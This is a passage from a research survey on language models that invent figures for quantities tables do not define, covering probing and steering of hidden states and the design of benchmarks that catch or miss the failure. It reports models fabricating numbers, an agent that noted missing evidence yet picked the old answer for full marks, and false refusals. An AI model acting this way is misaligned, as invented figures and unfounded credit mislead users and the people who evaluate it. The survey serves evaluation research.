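Usman also tested five of these models with software that enforced the schema and accepted the escape value, to rule out that they were merely following instructions to fill in the form. In about 200 trials, the models never used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the typical reaction, where it would have replaced a made-up answer. They were able to produce it, since they used it 12 times for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was.

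Instructions did not reliably prevent fabrication. In an earlier version of the task, a prompt that forbade models to infer sentiment reduced fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. When the output had required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though it eliminated fabrication by Phi-4. This comparison had only ten trials per model. Usman suggests that models follow the format instead of abstaining because developers have trained them to treat the format as a strict rule and abstention as a preference. The differences between the Claude models fit that explanation, but the experiment did not examine their training.

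A model that uses an escape value may still use it inconsistently. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two GPT-5.4 models read hospital discharge notes and mark each of 17 items "yes", "no" or "not documented", using three wordings of the same prompt. Most of the disagreement between prompts disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The models were therefore fairly consistent about what the notes confirmed, but not about whether a note ruled something out or never mentioned it. With numbers, the same distinction is between zero and a blank. The forms also included counts, such as the number of specialist consultations, but Murin did not analyse them.

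Developers can at least have a system record figures missing from the source differently from figures it failed to extract. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a system that reads summaries of cancer cases and returns the reported number, or "unknown" if the summary does not mention one. If the model's answer fails the system's checks three times, the system leaves the field out and logs the error.

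Escape values can also cause false refusals. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) studied true-or-false questions that offered "Unknown" as a third option. When the model chose "Unknown" for an answerable question, it had the answer in 32% to 41% of cases, by two separate estimates.

Removing fixed options altogether may also encourage caution. In one category of *VisionTrap* (2025), which asked unanswerable questions about images, GPT-4o abstained in 57% of cases with a list of answers and 89% without one. *CLADE* (2026), a study of medical questions with incomplete evidence, found more caution in free text too, but avoided comparing the two formats directly because writing an answer is also harder than choosing one.

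### When the calculation always runs

A required form cannot explain the spreadsheet results, because GPT-5.5 was free to decline when given a broken spreadsheet. It usually didn't, although it nearly always declined in the *PhantomFill* prose trials, where it was also free to. This is probably because a broken workbook still contains columns to add or average, while a post without replies leaves nothing to summarise.

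The scoring argument may explain why models do not look more carefully. Suppose that a check would always reveal whether a quantity is defined, but that its time and effort would lower the score by c points. Checking would change the expected score of a model that otherwise always answers from (1 − u)p to (1 − u)p + u − c, which is an improvement only if u is greater than c. If every training question is answerable, checking never improves the score. This would fit the near-total failure on conflicting records, which cause no error and which a model finds only by looking for them. This explanation remains a conjecture, because the experiments on reasoning training measured how often models refused, not how often they checked their data.

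It also leaves out cases where the model did check. GPT-5.5, for example, found that the two "Total Score" columns differed and averaged one of them anyway, though it could have reported the conflict in one more sentence.

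## Do models internally register that no valid answer exists?

When a model gives a completion rate for South, which made no referrals, either it never represented the fact that 0/0 has no value, or it represented this fact and answered anyway. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, call the first an encoding failure and the second a routing failure. Both produce the same invented number, so the answer alone doesn't show which occurred. Intermediate steps sometimes do, as with GPT-5.5 and the two "Total Score" columns. But a model may represent something it never writes down, so researchers have examined the internal calculations of open models, which anyone can inspect.

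### Reading hidden states

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can train a probe, a simple separate program, to predict from the hidden states whether a question has an answer.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether probes could detect unanswerable questions from the hidden states of three models. The questions were about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. The probes had an F1 above 0.75 for every model and dataset. On SQuAD 2.0, the probe for the Flan-UL2 model scored 0.90, while the model's own replies scored only 0.46 because it answered so many of the unanswerable questions. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the score for the replies rose to 0.92 and the probe's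 stayed at 0.90.

Finding a signal with a probe does not show that the model uses it. The probe is trained on examples labelled by researchers, and it may detect information that does not affect the model's reply. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, makes this point about its own probes. They could identify parts of a correct solution even when the model failed to produce one, but the paper does not conclude that the model had solved the problem internally.

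To find out whether a model uses an internal signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the replies change. Slobodkin and colleagues altered Flan-UL2's hidden states so that no linear probe could tell from them whether a question was answerable. The F1 of the model's replies on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 0.50 to 0.31, so the model had probably been using some of the signal. Exact answers to the answerable questions also fell, from 87% to 82%, so the change did some damage beyond removing the signal.

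### Calculations that break a rule

Du and Hu distinguish three classes of question that a model should not simply answer.

| Class | What is wrong | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural impossibility | A formal rule leaves no valid answer | South's completion rate |
| Insufficient evidence | An answer may exist, but the material does not settle it | Average waiting time |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | "Why did East have more visits than North?" |

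Their main tests concern structural impossibility, in 800 pairs of mathematics prompts and 800 pairs of Python prompts. When asked for cot(−540°), a model answered 0, but the cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine, which here gives −1/0. When asked for the result of `(1).startswith("1")`, a model answered True, but the code causes an error because `startswith` works on text, not numbers. Each impossible prompt is paired with an answerable one that uses the same kind of operation, as 84 ÷ 4 would be for 84 ÷ 0. Prompt length does not predict whether a prompt is answerable.

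The researchers recorded the hidden state h at the end of each prompt, before the model wrote anything. They used half of the prompts to find a direction in the space of hidden states that separates the two types, and the other half to test it:

1. Find the 100 directions along which the answerable prompts vary most, and remove the part of every hidden state that lies along them. Write r for what is left.
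2. Average r over the impossible prompts and over the answerable ones, and subtract: d = mean(r, impossible) − mean(r, answerable).
3. Score each test prompt by how closely its own r points in the direction d.

The first step removes what answerable prompts share, such as topic and sentence structure. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one that varied widely with wording and one that rose slightly when no answer existed. The variation from wording would hide the slight rise in the second number unless the researchers removed it first.

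The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen impossible prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, each tested on mathematics and on code, the mean AUC was 0.939 and the lowest was 0.841. Without the removal in the first step, the mean was 0.907, so that step helped but was not essential.

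The direction separated hard answerable questions from easy ones with an AUC of only 0.61, so it does not simply measure difficulty. Most of the signal carried over between mathematics and code. When the researchers found the direction in one and tested it on the other, AUC fell by an average of 0.08.

The averages conceal large differences between types of impossibility. These ranges come from a breakdown of eight models.

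| Fault | Example | AUC, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Division by zero in mathematics | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.97–1.00 |
| A name that the code never defines | `undef + 1` | 0.97–1.00 |
| An item that a list or dictionary lacks | `[1,2,3][10]` | 0.58–0.98 |
| An undefined trigonometric value | tan(π/2) | 0.67–0.87 |
| The inverse of a matrix that has none | Rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.55–0.96 |

The signal is nearly perfect when the fault is visible in the prompt, but often weaker when the model has to work something out first. Finding that the matrix has no inverse, for example, requires calculating that 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 is zero. The cot(−540°) prompt belongs to one of the weaker categories, so some failures on prompts like it may be encoding failures after all.

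### Why the signal may not lead to a refusal

Du and Hu start their explanation of the routing failure with earlier research that traced safety refusals in many models to a single direction in their hidden states. That direction is the difference between the average state for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones. If models used the same mechanism to decline impossible calculations, the impossibility direction should point roughly the same way.

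The two directions were nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.087, where 1 would mean that they coincide and 0 that they are at right angles. The average was this low partly because the features that answerable prompts share had been removed. Without that step, the average was 0.240 and the cosine reached 0.781 in one test, though most of this overlap came from the shared features. The directions were also nearly perpendicular in models that had not yet had instruction training, so that training did not create the separation.

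The two directions may differ only because harmful requests and impossible sums are different subjects, so Du and Hu built a third direction from impossible prompts alone, by comparing those where the model acknowledged the problem with those where it answered anyway. This direction was related to the impossibility direction but far from identical, with a cosine of about 0.40. With only about 50 prompts per test, random noise would tend to lower the measured cosine, so the true value may be higher.

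A model can respond well to an impossible calculation without a safety refusal, which limits what the comparison with safety refusals can show. In the tests behind the third direction, models acknowledged the problem in 184 of 386 impossible prompts, or 48%. None of the replies met a strict test for refusal, such as saying "I cannot answer". Du and Hu take this as further evidence that recognition does not lead to refusal, but "undefined" is a better reply to 84 ÷ 0 than "I cannot answer" because it gives the reason. The low cosine shows that safety training is unlikely to fix the problem by itself, but it does not explain why the models replied well in about half of the cases and not the rest.

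Different reasons for abstaining may also have more in common than Du and Hu's result suggests. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ambiguous questions, gaps in a model's knowledge and safety refusals, and found that the directions for the three partly overlap.

### Strengthening and weakening the signal

Researchers can also test whether a direction affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model writes:

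h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the signal and a negative one weakens it. Du and Hu steered four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and compared the results with steering along a random direction of the same size. They strengthened the signal on answerable prompts to see whether the model would treat a valid calculation as invalid, and weakened it on impossible prompts where the model had originally acknowledged the flaw.

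In 10 of the 16 mathematics and code tests, steering changed the model's behaviour 33 to 52 percentage points more often than the random direction did. Mistral-7B was the only model to exceed 30 points in both directions and both subjects. Stronger steering did not always work better, because it could make the model produce gibberish. Language models helped label the replies, and a person reviewed only the uncertain cases. In one set, a second check overturned 10 of 37 apparent changes, but the set's main result stayed the same.

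These tests show that the direction can affect behaviour, but they do not measure how often strengthening it stops a model from inventing an answer. A broader test of 16 models comes closer to measuring this. Steering at the best strength for each model reduced made-up answers to impossible prompts by an average of 13 points in mathematics and 9 in code. These modest gains are uncertain because the test used cruder automatic labels and did not subtract the effect of a random direction.

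Steering had the least effect when the passage did not contain the answer. On these questions, the broader test found an average reduction of only 0.4 points. In the main test, strengthening the signal on answerable questions had an effect of 4 to 24 points. The researchers could not reliably test weakening it on unanswerable questions because each model had acknowledged that the answer was missing in at most four of them.

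The prompt may be partly responsible. It consisted of a passage, a question and the word "Answer:", with no suggestion that abstaining was acceptable. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) used a prompt that told two models to reply "unanswerable" if necessary. When steered strongly along an internal direction, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. The researchers had chosen the direction because it was effective at making the models write "unanswerable", so it may represent that reply more than the lack of an answer.

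The direction that best detects a property may work poorly for changing behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for detecting true statements had only 21% to 64% as much steering effect as the direction given by a simple difference of averages. They also steered three models toward abstaining on factual questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept giving the same wrong answer.

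Steering may have little effect on many of the numbers that models invent when answering questions about tables. A model that averages the wrong column will probably get the same figure each time, and steering barely affected consistent errors.

### Doubts that arise during reasoning

A reasoning model may also begin to represent a flaw in a question only after working on the question for a while. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, using five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models the flawed mathematics problems that Shi, Zhao and Song created with o3-mini, and told them to make no assumptions and to say "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

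The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they made up what was missing, as when one added a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. In other cases, which the researchers call cognitive fixation, a model kept returning to the same difficulty until it reached the 10,000-token limit. One Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1 made up an answer on 28% of the flawed test problems and fixated on 55%.

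The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model correctly abstained at least once. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were right. This second test is weaker evidence because the researchers had told the models that the problem had a flaw, and the models might not have found it otherwise.

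Probes gave more direct evidence. Their accuracy in telling flawed problems from sound ones rose as the reasoning progressed, exceeding 80% by the end for most models. But by then the model might already have written that information was missing, and the probe could be detecting that text. Du and Hu's result does not have this weakness because they read the hidden states before the model wrote anything.

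Liu and colleagues used the probe to build an intervention. At the end of each segment of reasoning, the probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reasoning short, inserts a warning that information may be missing, and tells the model to stop and say "I don't know" if it would have to guess. The table shows the percentages without and with the intervention.

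| Model | Flawed problems: abstained | Flawed problems: correct reason | Sound problems: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17 → 61 | 14 → 53 | 62 → 61 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21 → 74 | 19 → 62 | 70 → 67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37 → 74 | 33 → 63 | 70 → 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47 → 75 | 42 → 64 | 61 → 62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54 → 78 | 48 → 69 | 67 → 65 |

Abstention rose sharply in every model, with little loss of accuracy on sound problems. The warning was important to this result. When the researchers removed it and only cut the reasoning short, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 44% of flawed problems instead of 74%, and its rate of made-up answers was 35%, up from 25% with no intervention.

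The probe also worked better than asking the model for interim answers and intervening when it said "I don't know". Using interim answers produced abstentions on 42% of flawed problems for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 67% for Qwen3-8B. The hidden states therefore held useful information that the interim answers did not fully reveal. But with the probe, an outside program reads the signal and turns it into an instruction, so the probe's success does not show that the model uses the signal without that intervention.

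### How far the results apply to tables

None of these studies tested a model on a table that doesn't define the requested quantity, so any conclusion about tables depends on how closely their questions resemble the clinic examples.

| Clinic question | Closest tested case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South's completion rate | Division by zero | Nearly perfect detection; steering often worked in mathematics and code |
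| Average waiting time | A passage without the answer | Good detection; steering results depended on the test |
| Efficiency score | A mathematics problem with an undefined operation | Probes often detected flawed problems by the end of the reasoning |
| Visits at North, with two conflicting records | None | Unknown |

South's rate is the best match, but the tests make the fault easier to see. A prompt that asks for 84 ÷ 0 shows the zero next to the division sign. For South, the model has to find the right row, recall that the rate is completed referrals divided by referrals, and see that both are zero. This task is closer to the matrix example, where detection varied widely between models. In a larger table, the zero might appear only after the model has filtered thousands of rows.

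*Dr. No* (2026), a study of steering in models that take both images and text, found a similar limit. Its method worked mainly when parts of the prompt were inconsistent with one another, and less well when the model had to combine several facts to detect the gap.

A model that writes SQL from the schema alone cannot represent South's zero, because the schema contains no data. The zero can affect the model's reply only if the system returns the query's result or error to the model. If the system returns neither, the failure to encode the zero lies with the system, which never gave the model the information.

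A missing waiting-time column is more like a passage that lacks the answer. Slobodkin and colleagues found a readable signal in such cases, and Lavi and colleagues showed that steering can produce abstentions if the prompt allows them. The closest evidence from databases is in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to choose the tables and columns that a question needed. The model gave its choices a probability close to 1 whether they were right or wrong. Classifiers that read its hidden layers detected errors much better than those probabilities did. But every question had a correct choice, so the study does not show whether a model registers that no column fits.

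Model size is another limit. Du and Hu probed models of up to 70 billion parameters, but their main steering tests stopped at 14 billion, and outside researchers cannot inspect the hidden states of the leading closed models. The written output of those closed models still suggests that routing failures persist. Like the smaller models that Gu and colleagues tested, the agents in the simulated industrial projects often recorded a problem and continued anyway.

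Conflicting records may be different. If the model never compares the two rows for North, it may not register that they conflict, and making it more likely to refuse when it recognizes a problem would not help.

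## Which test designs reveal the failure, and which miss it?

Many tests of table question answering contain only questions that can be answered from the table. Such a test cannot show how often a system invents numbers, and it can favour a system that never declines.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of nearly identical questions. One question in each pair is answerable, and the other asks for a quantity the table does not define. System A always gives a number and gets 90 of the answerable questions right. System B gets 80 of the answerable questions right and declines 70 of the undefined ones. System C declines every question.

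| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions right, out of 100 | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| Undefined questions caught, out of 100 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Score on all 200 | 45% | 75% | 50% |
| Pairs with both questions right | 0 | 50 to 70 | 0 |

On the answerable questions alone, A leads. On all 200, B leads and A finishes behind C, which is useless.

The combined score also depends on the mix of questions. If a share u of them is undefined, A scores 0.9(1 − u) and B scores 0.8(1 − u) + 0.7u, so A beats B whenever u is below one in eight. A developer who expects one undefined question in twenty, and builds the test to match, would rank A first at 85.5% against 79.5%, even though A invents a number for every undefined question. A test should therefore report scores on defined and undefined questions separately.

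The last row of the table counts a pair only if the system gets both questions right, so a system that always answers and one that always declines both score zero. B's score depends on how often its mistakes fall in the same pairs. A pair score is a useful addition, but it does not show which question the system got wrong.

### Tests in which every question has an answer

A test can include badly damaged tables and still never require a refusal. In *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote programs that add faults to tables, such as blanks, placeholder values and contradictions. They also defined a repaired version of each table, from which another program computes the correct answer. The repair restores a faulty value if other cells determine it, as height and weight determine body mass index, and otherwise drops the row. Every question therefore has a single correct answer.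 *RADAR* also excludes cases with several plausible corrections, which are the ones most likely to leave a quantity underdetermined.

The clinic table does not determine East's number of distinct patients, so the repair would drop East and give an average of 70 patients per clinic, the same impossible figure that SQL returns. This rule would mark a model correct for silently skipping East and wrong for explaining the gap and declining to answer. Shi and colleagues scored a similar case the opposite way. The value for one of 21 suppliers was missing, and they counted averaging the other 20 as a failure. The two tests assume different conventions for unusable rows. If the prompt says to leave such rows out, the table defines the average over the rest.

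With code, OpenAI's o4-mini answered all of the *RADAR* questions correctly on clean tables, but only 50.9% of them when data were missing and 41.1% when cells contradicted each other. The faults often led to a wrong result, but the scores don't show how often the model invented a number, because exact matching gives a refusal the same zero as a wrong figure. In a further comparison, all four reasoning models did better with code when the right repair was to drop a row than when it was to restore a value. Gu and colleagues saw models routinely drop incomplete rows without identifying the fault, and doing so earns credit in this test.

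A follow-up study separated finding errors from handling them. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, reviewed 154 damaged tables from *RADAR* by hand and gave three models each table in three forms: unchanged, with every relevant error marked, and fully repaired. For the marked tables, the models were told to correct a value if the table supported a replacement and otherwise to exclude the row. When the models could run code, their accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points lower on marked tables than on repaired ones, and marking the errors made no clear difference compared with leaving the tables unchanged. Evidently, telling a model where the errors are is not enough for it to handle them correctly. But the instructions again gave the models no reason to decline to answer, so the study does not show whether they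 would have recognised a quantity that no repair could recover.

The study also shows that test results can depend on where a fault is placed. When asked to list the faulty rows without using code, GPT-5 Mini found all of them in 43.9% of trials if they were near the top of the table and in 60.6% if they were near the bottom. In 13 of the 154 tables, the reviewers found no error that could affect the answer, even though the original programs were meant to create one.

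*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) screened out the unsupported numbers that could have revealed the failure. The researchers took sentences from US companies' annual reports, hid a number in each, and asked models to restore it from the tables in the report. In a pilot, financial experts examined 1,124 hidden numbers and judged that the tables did not support 824 of them (73%). The researchers tested models only on the other 300. For the main test, they kept a number only if three language models all called it answerable, and they told the tested models that the blank held "a single positive value".

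That makes sense because their purpose was to measure how often models misread or miscalculate figures that the tables support. Some of the 824 would also have made poor questions, since the label covered irrelevant items such as phone numbers. But a high score on *FAITH* doesn't show how a model would handle the rest. The filter was also imperfect. In the pilot, all three models called 287 numbers answerable, but the experts disagreed with the models about 11 of them. At that rate, about 90 of the 2,406 numbers in the main test would lack support in the tables, and a model could earn credit for them only by supplying a figure anyway.

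### Marking that keeps the old answer

Removing information from a question reveals little if the marking scheme stays the same. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed necessary premises from exam-style finance questions in English and Chinese. One original question stated that a bond's yield would fall by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). The revised version left out that figure and asked for it, with 10, 20, 25 and 30 as the options. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 with a stated confidence of 85, explaining that 10 or 20 would not be enough and 30 would be more than enough. Nothing in the question supported this, but the marking scheme still treated 25 as correct.

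In a third format, the researchers replaced the old answer with "none of the above" and counted that option as correct. On the bond question, the model wrote that it could not answer and then chose 20. The table shows GPT-5.1-mini's overall accuracy, in per cent.

| Format | Counted as correct | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The justified answer | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| Premise removed | The original answer | 89.0 | 68.5 |
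| Premise removed and original answer replaced | "None of the above" | 68.2 | 30.6 |

In English, the model scored higher after the questions lost information needed to answer them. Not every original question has a revised version, so the revised set may have been easier. Either way, the 89% measures how often the model's guess matched the old answer.

A "none of the above" option is an improvement, but it does not mean the same as "cannot be determined". If the bond's yield could have fallen by any amount, 20 and 25 are both possible, and a careful reader has no basis for rejecting every option. A test of undefined quantities needs either a "cannot be determined" option or open-ended questions.

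Dai and colleagues also checked whether the models' explanations identified the missing premise. On the English questions, the finance model XuanYuan3-70B chose the answer scored as correct 84.7% of the time but identified the missing premise only 8.4% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 89.1% and 20.7%. Three open models have the same accuracy, to two decimal places, in both formats with a premise removed and in both languages, so the paper may have reported one set of results twice. Even if it did, the gap between answers and explanations would remain.

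### Credit that survives without the evidence

Eliminating the other options on a multiple-choice test is another way for a model to score without using the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested AI agents on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. They deleted the evidence for the correct option from the data files and left the questions unchanged. One question was which gene marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The correct answer was PECAM1, which they had deleted from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was not in the dataset, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks.

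Across three Claude models, the average score fell only from 95% to 77% when the evidence was deleted. The models scored 83% with no data files, so much of the score probably came from prior knowledge. In 35% of the runs with deleted evidence, the agent said that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs it still chose the old answer.

Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit models still earned after data were deleted, and did not reduce their accuracy on the intact data. Forcing models to choose an answer had therefore hidden much of their ability to recognise that data were missing. A model cannot eliminate options on a free-form numerical question, but it can still recall or guess a figure.

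Zhang and Li also reversed the evidence, so that the data supported a different option. They counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent was right on the original data, followed the reversal, and reacted to the deletion by changing its answer or reporting the gap. By this measure, the Claude models' average fell from 95% to 41%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ordinary accuracy, at 87%, but the highest grounded accuracy, at 56%. Part of its lead came from switching answers after the deletion without saying that anything was missing. When the researchers required agents to report the gap explicitly, every agent they tested scored between 17% and 28%.

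These results support testing each agent on paired runs, one with the data intact and one with the needed evidence removed. Two agents can take the same steps and give the same answers on intact data but respond differently when the evidence is missing, so a grader that sees only the intact run cannot tell them apart, even from the log.

### Tables that look as if they hold the answer

In a large organisation, a system often has to find the right table before it can use it. In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) test this step with TCR-Bench. For each of its 209 questions, one table contains the answer, and several similar "siblings" made from the same source do not. A question might ask which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. One table covers that quarter, while a sibling with nearly the same columns covers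 other periods.

Among search systems that rank tables by how closely their meaning matches the question, the best put a table from the right group first for 67.0% of questions, but put the table with the answer first for only 18.2%, close to the rate expected from choosing randomly within the group. Adding a second model that read each candidate table alongside the question raised the 18.2% to 57.4%. The problem occurs with real tables as well as artificial siblings. On a small collection of a company's real tables, one search system found the right group 94.8% of the time and the right table 14.3%.

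Poor retrieval also made the final answers worse. A language model scored 0.755 out of 1 when it received the correct table, but at most 0.330 when it received the top five search results. These scores do not separate wrong answers from refusals. The collection also always contained the answer, so refusal was never the best possible response from the system as a whole.

The researchers could turn this into a test of undefined quantities by removing only the correct table and keeping the closely related ones. The right response would then be to decline, even though every search result would look relevant. This would be harder than a question about an unrelated subject, and it would resemble the ordinary mistake of asking for third-quarter figures before anyone has uploaded them.

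### Penalties for wrong numbers

Some tests mix answerable and unanswerable questions and penalize a wrong number more than a refusal. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) does this for text-to-SQL, and half of its questions have no valid query. One of these asks for the average attendance capacity of a set of shows, but the database records only attendance. A system averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4.

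Under their scoring rule, a correct query or a justified abstention earns 1 point and a false refusal earns 0. An incorrect query loses c points, as does any query for a question that has no valid query. The final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage.

To apply this to the three systems above, suppose that B's 20 failures on answerable questions consist of 5 wrong numbers and 15 false refusals. The scores are then

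A: (90 − 110c) / 200  
B: (150 − 35c) / 200  
C: 100 / 200

| Penalty c | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | −10% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 10 | −505% | −100% | 50% |

B beats C only while c is below about 1.4. At c = 10, which Lee and colleagues call moderately strict, the system that never answers wins easily. That ranking is reasonable if a wrong number does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but it is little help in judging which system people could use.

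The published results show the same problem. At c = 10, the 14 systems produced 56 scores on four datasets, and only two exceeded the 50% that a system would get by always abstaining. One came from a system that answered a single question, correctly, and declined the rest. The other came from a system that answered only 9% of the answerable questions correctly. The systems used models such as T5 and GPT-3.5, which are long out of date, but a newer model could also do well on this score by answering very little.

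A penalty is most useful after a test has reported the separate counts. A hospital and a marketing team can then choose different values of c and calculate their own scores from the same results.

### How to score a reply

A refusal rate depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. The table compares three ways of scoring replies to the question of how many distinct people visited North and South. The clinic table is consistent with any number from 80 to 140.

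| Reply | Any caveat counts as abstention | Half credit for a number with a caveat | Number and reason recorded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| "140." | 0 | 0 | Invented number, no gap reported |
| "140, though some people may have visited both." | 1 | 0.5 | Invented number, gap reported |
| "I don't know." | 1 | 0 | No number, no reason |
| "The table does not record how many people visited both." | 1 | 1 | No number, correct reason |

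The first scoring column resembles the rule in *AbstentionBench*, and the second resembles the one Shi and colleagues used. Averaging half credit can give different systems the same score. A system that always gives 140 with a caveat scores 50%, as does one that refuses perfectly half the time and gives an unqualified 140 the other half. The difference matters if software copies only the number. A correct range, such as "between 80 and 140", should have its own category.

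Recording the reason separately also protects against credit for indiscriminate refusals, whose reasons would be absent or wrong.

Large tests usually have another language model judge those reasons, and Zhang and Li show how this can go wrong. They gave two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the agents' logs and the original answer key without mentioning that the data might have changed. They then compared the scores of runs that followed the reversed evidence with the scores of runs that did not. The chance that the run that followed the evidence scored higher was 12% with one judge and 10% with the other, where 50% would mean no preference. When the instructions said that matching the key was not enough, the figures rose to 83% and 73%. When a test asks for an undefined quantity, the judge should therefore receive a description of the defect, as in the spreadsheet test by Shi and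 colleagues, but not the number that was correct before the edit.

A program can more easily check whether a reply contains a number if the system puts its final answer in a separate field, which must accept an empty value. Usman's *PhantomFill* experiments suggest that even an optional field can change how a model behaves, so a test should state its output format and ideally include prose replies too.

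Warning models about faults can also change a test's results. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and their co-authors told every model to watch for all five kinds of fault. In the text-to-SQL test by Lin and colleagues, a general warning roughly doubled the share of flawed questions that models caught. Running a test both with and without a warning shows how much a developer could gain by adding one.

### Proving that the number is gone

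A refusal is correct only if the quantity is undefined, so a test needs proof that it is. The set V suggests how to prove this. The test writer can write down two completions that fit all the remaining data and conventions but give different answers. For the patients of North and South, one completion could have complete overlap and the other none. Dai and colleagues formally require the same of their revised questions, whose remaining premises must allow consistent interpretations with different conclusions.

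Two completions of the table that give different answers prove that it does not define the quantity, but a failed search for another way to calculate the answer does not. When records conflict or break an arithmetic rule, the set of possible answers, V, is empty, so there are no two values to compare and a different argument is needed. For the conflicting rows at North, the author would have to show that no table can satisfy both the records and the rule of one row per clinic.

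A proof covers only the data its author knows about, and files can contain more. While developing their test, Zhang and Li found that an agent had detected a data swap from a file name stored in a compressed file's header. The data files also came with precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original evidence. The researchers therefore ran every version, including the unedited one, through the same program, which removed the summaries and standardised the headers. A spreadsheet could similarly leak a deleted value, for instance through a total on another sheet.

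The model may also answer from memory instead of from the data. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with the data barely changed. A numerical test can guard against this by using figures that have never been published.

Test designers also have to show that models react to the missing evidence and not to signs of editing. Zhang and Li made control versions by shuffling the data and renaming identifiers without changing the evidence. The Claude models gave the same answer as before in 98% of cases, which matched their consistency when they repeated a task.

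The questions labeled answerable also need checking. Zhang and Li dropped four of their 22 candidate questions because the original data did not support the official answers. If such questions stay in a test, it counts correct refusals as false ones.

### A specification

A sound test of whether a system recognises undefined quantities would meet these conditions:

1. **Pairs.** Each undefined question has an answerable partner with the same wording and prompt where possible. The set covers missing fields, missing values, conflicts, broken arithmetic rules, hidden overlaps and unset formulas.
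2. **Conventions.** The files or the prompt say what a row represents, what a blank means and whether to leave out unusable records.
3. **Proof.** A program computes each answerable result. Each undefined question comes with two completions that give different answers, or with an argument that no valid completion gives one.
4. **Clean files.** Both versions go through the same software, the position of the defect varies, and the figures are new to the model.
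5. **Freedom to decline.** The system can reply in its own words or leave the answer field empty. Every question runs once with a warning about possible defects and once without.
6. **Separate counts.** For answerable questions, the report gives the shares of right numbers, wrong numbers and false refusals. For undefined ones, it gives the shares of invented numbers with and without a caveat, grounded refusals, other refusals and correct ranges.
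7. **Checked judges.** Any model that grades replies knows what the defect is, and people check a sample of its verdicts from both halves.
8. **Enough questions of each type.** If a system catches 70 of 100 undefined questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 78%. If it catches 7 of 10 questions of one type, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to compare most systems.

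## What makes a system decline when the quantity is undefined?

Prompt warnings, escape values, finetuning on unanswerable problems and steering all make a model more likely to decline, but none guarantees it, and they can cause false refusals. A developer can get firmer guarantees by putting a program between the model and the user that blocks certain requests whatever the model does. Such a program can only enforce written rules, so developers usually start with a record of what an organisation's measures mean.

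### Writing the definitions down

A semantic layer records decisions that an experienced analyst would otherwise have to remember. It might specify that "revenue" excludes cancelled orders, that "region" means where the customer lives rather than where the store is, or that a return rate is the number of items returned divided by the number sold. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes two forms. One is a document that the model reads along with the question and may misapply or ignore. The other is code. The model chooses from the measures defined in the code and a program turns the choice into SQL, so a request for an undefined measure produces an error.

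Their benchmark tested the effect of a document that an analyst had written about a retailer's 25-table database. Three models were each asked 100 questions about the database twice, once with only the schema and once with the document, and had one attempt at writing a query each time. The researchers dropped one question because its reference query would not run. The table shows the percentage of the other 99 that each model got right.

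| Model | Schema only | With the document | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
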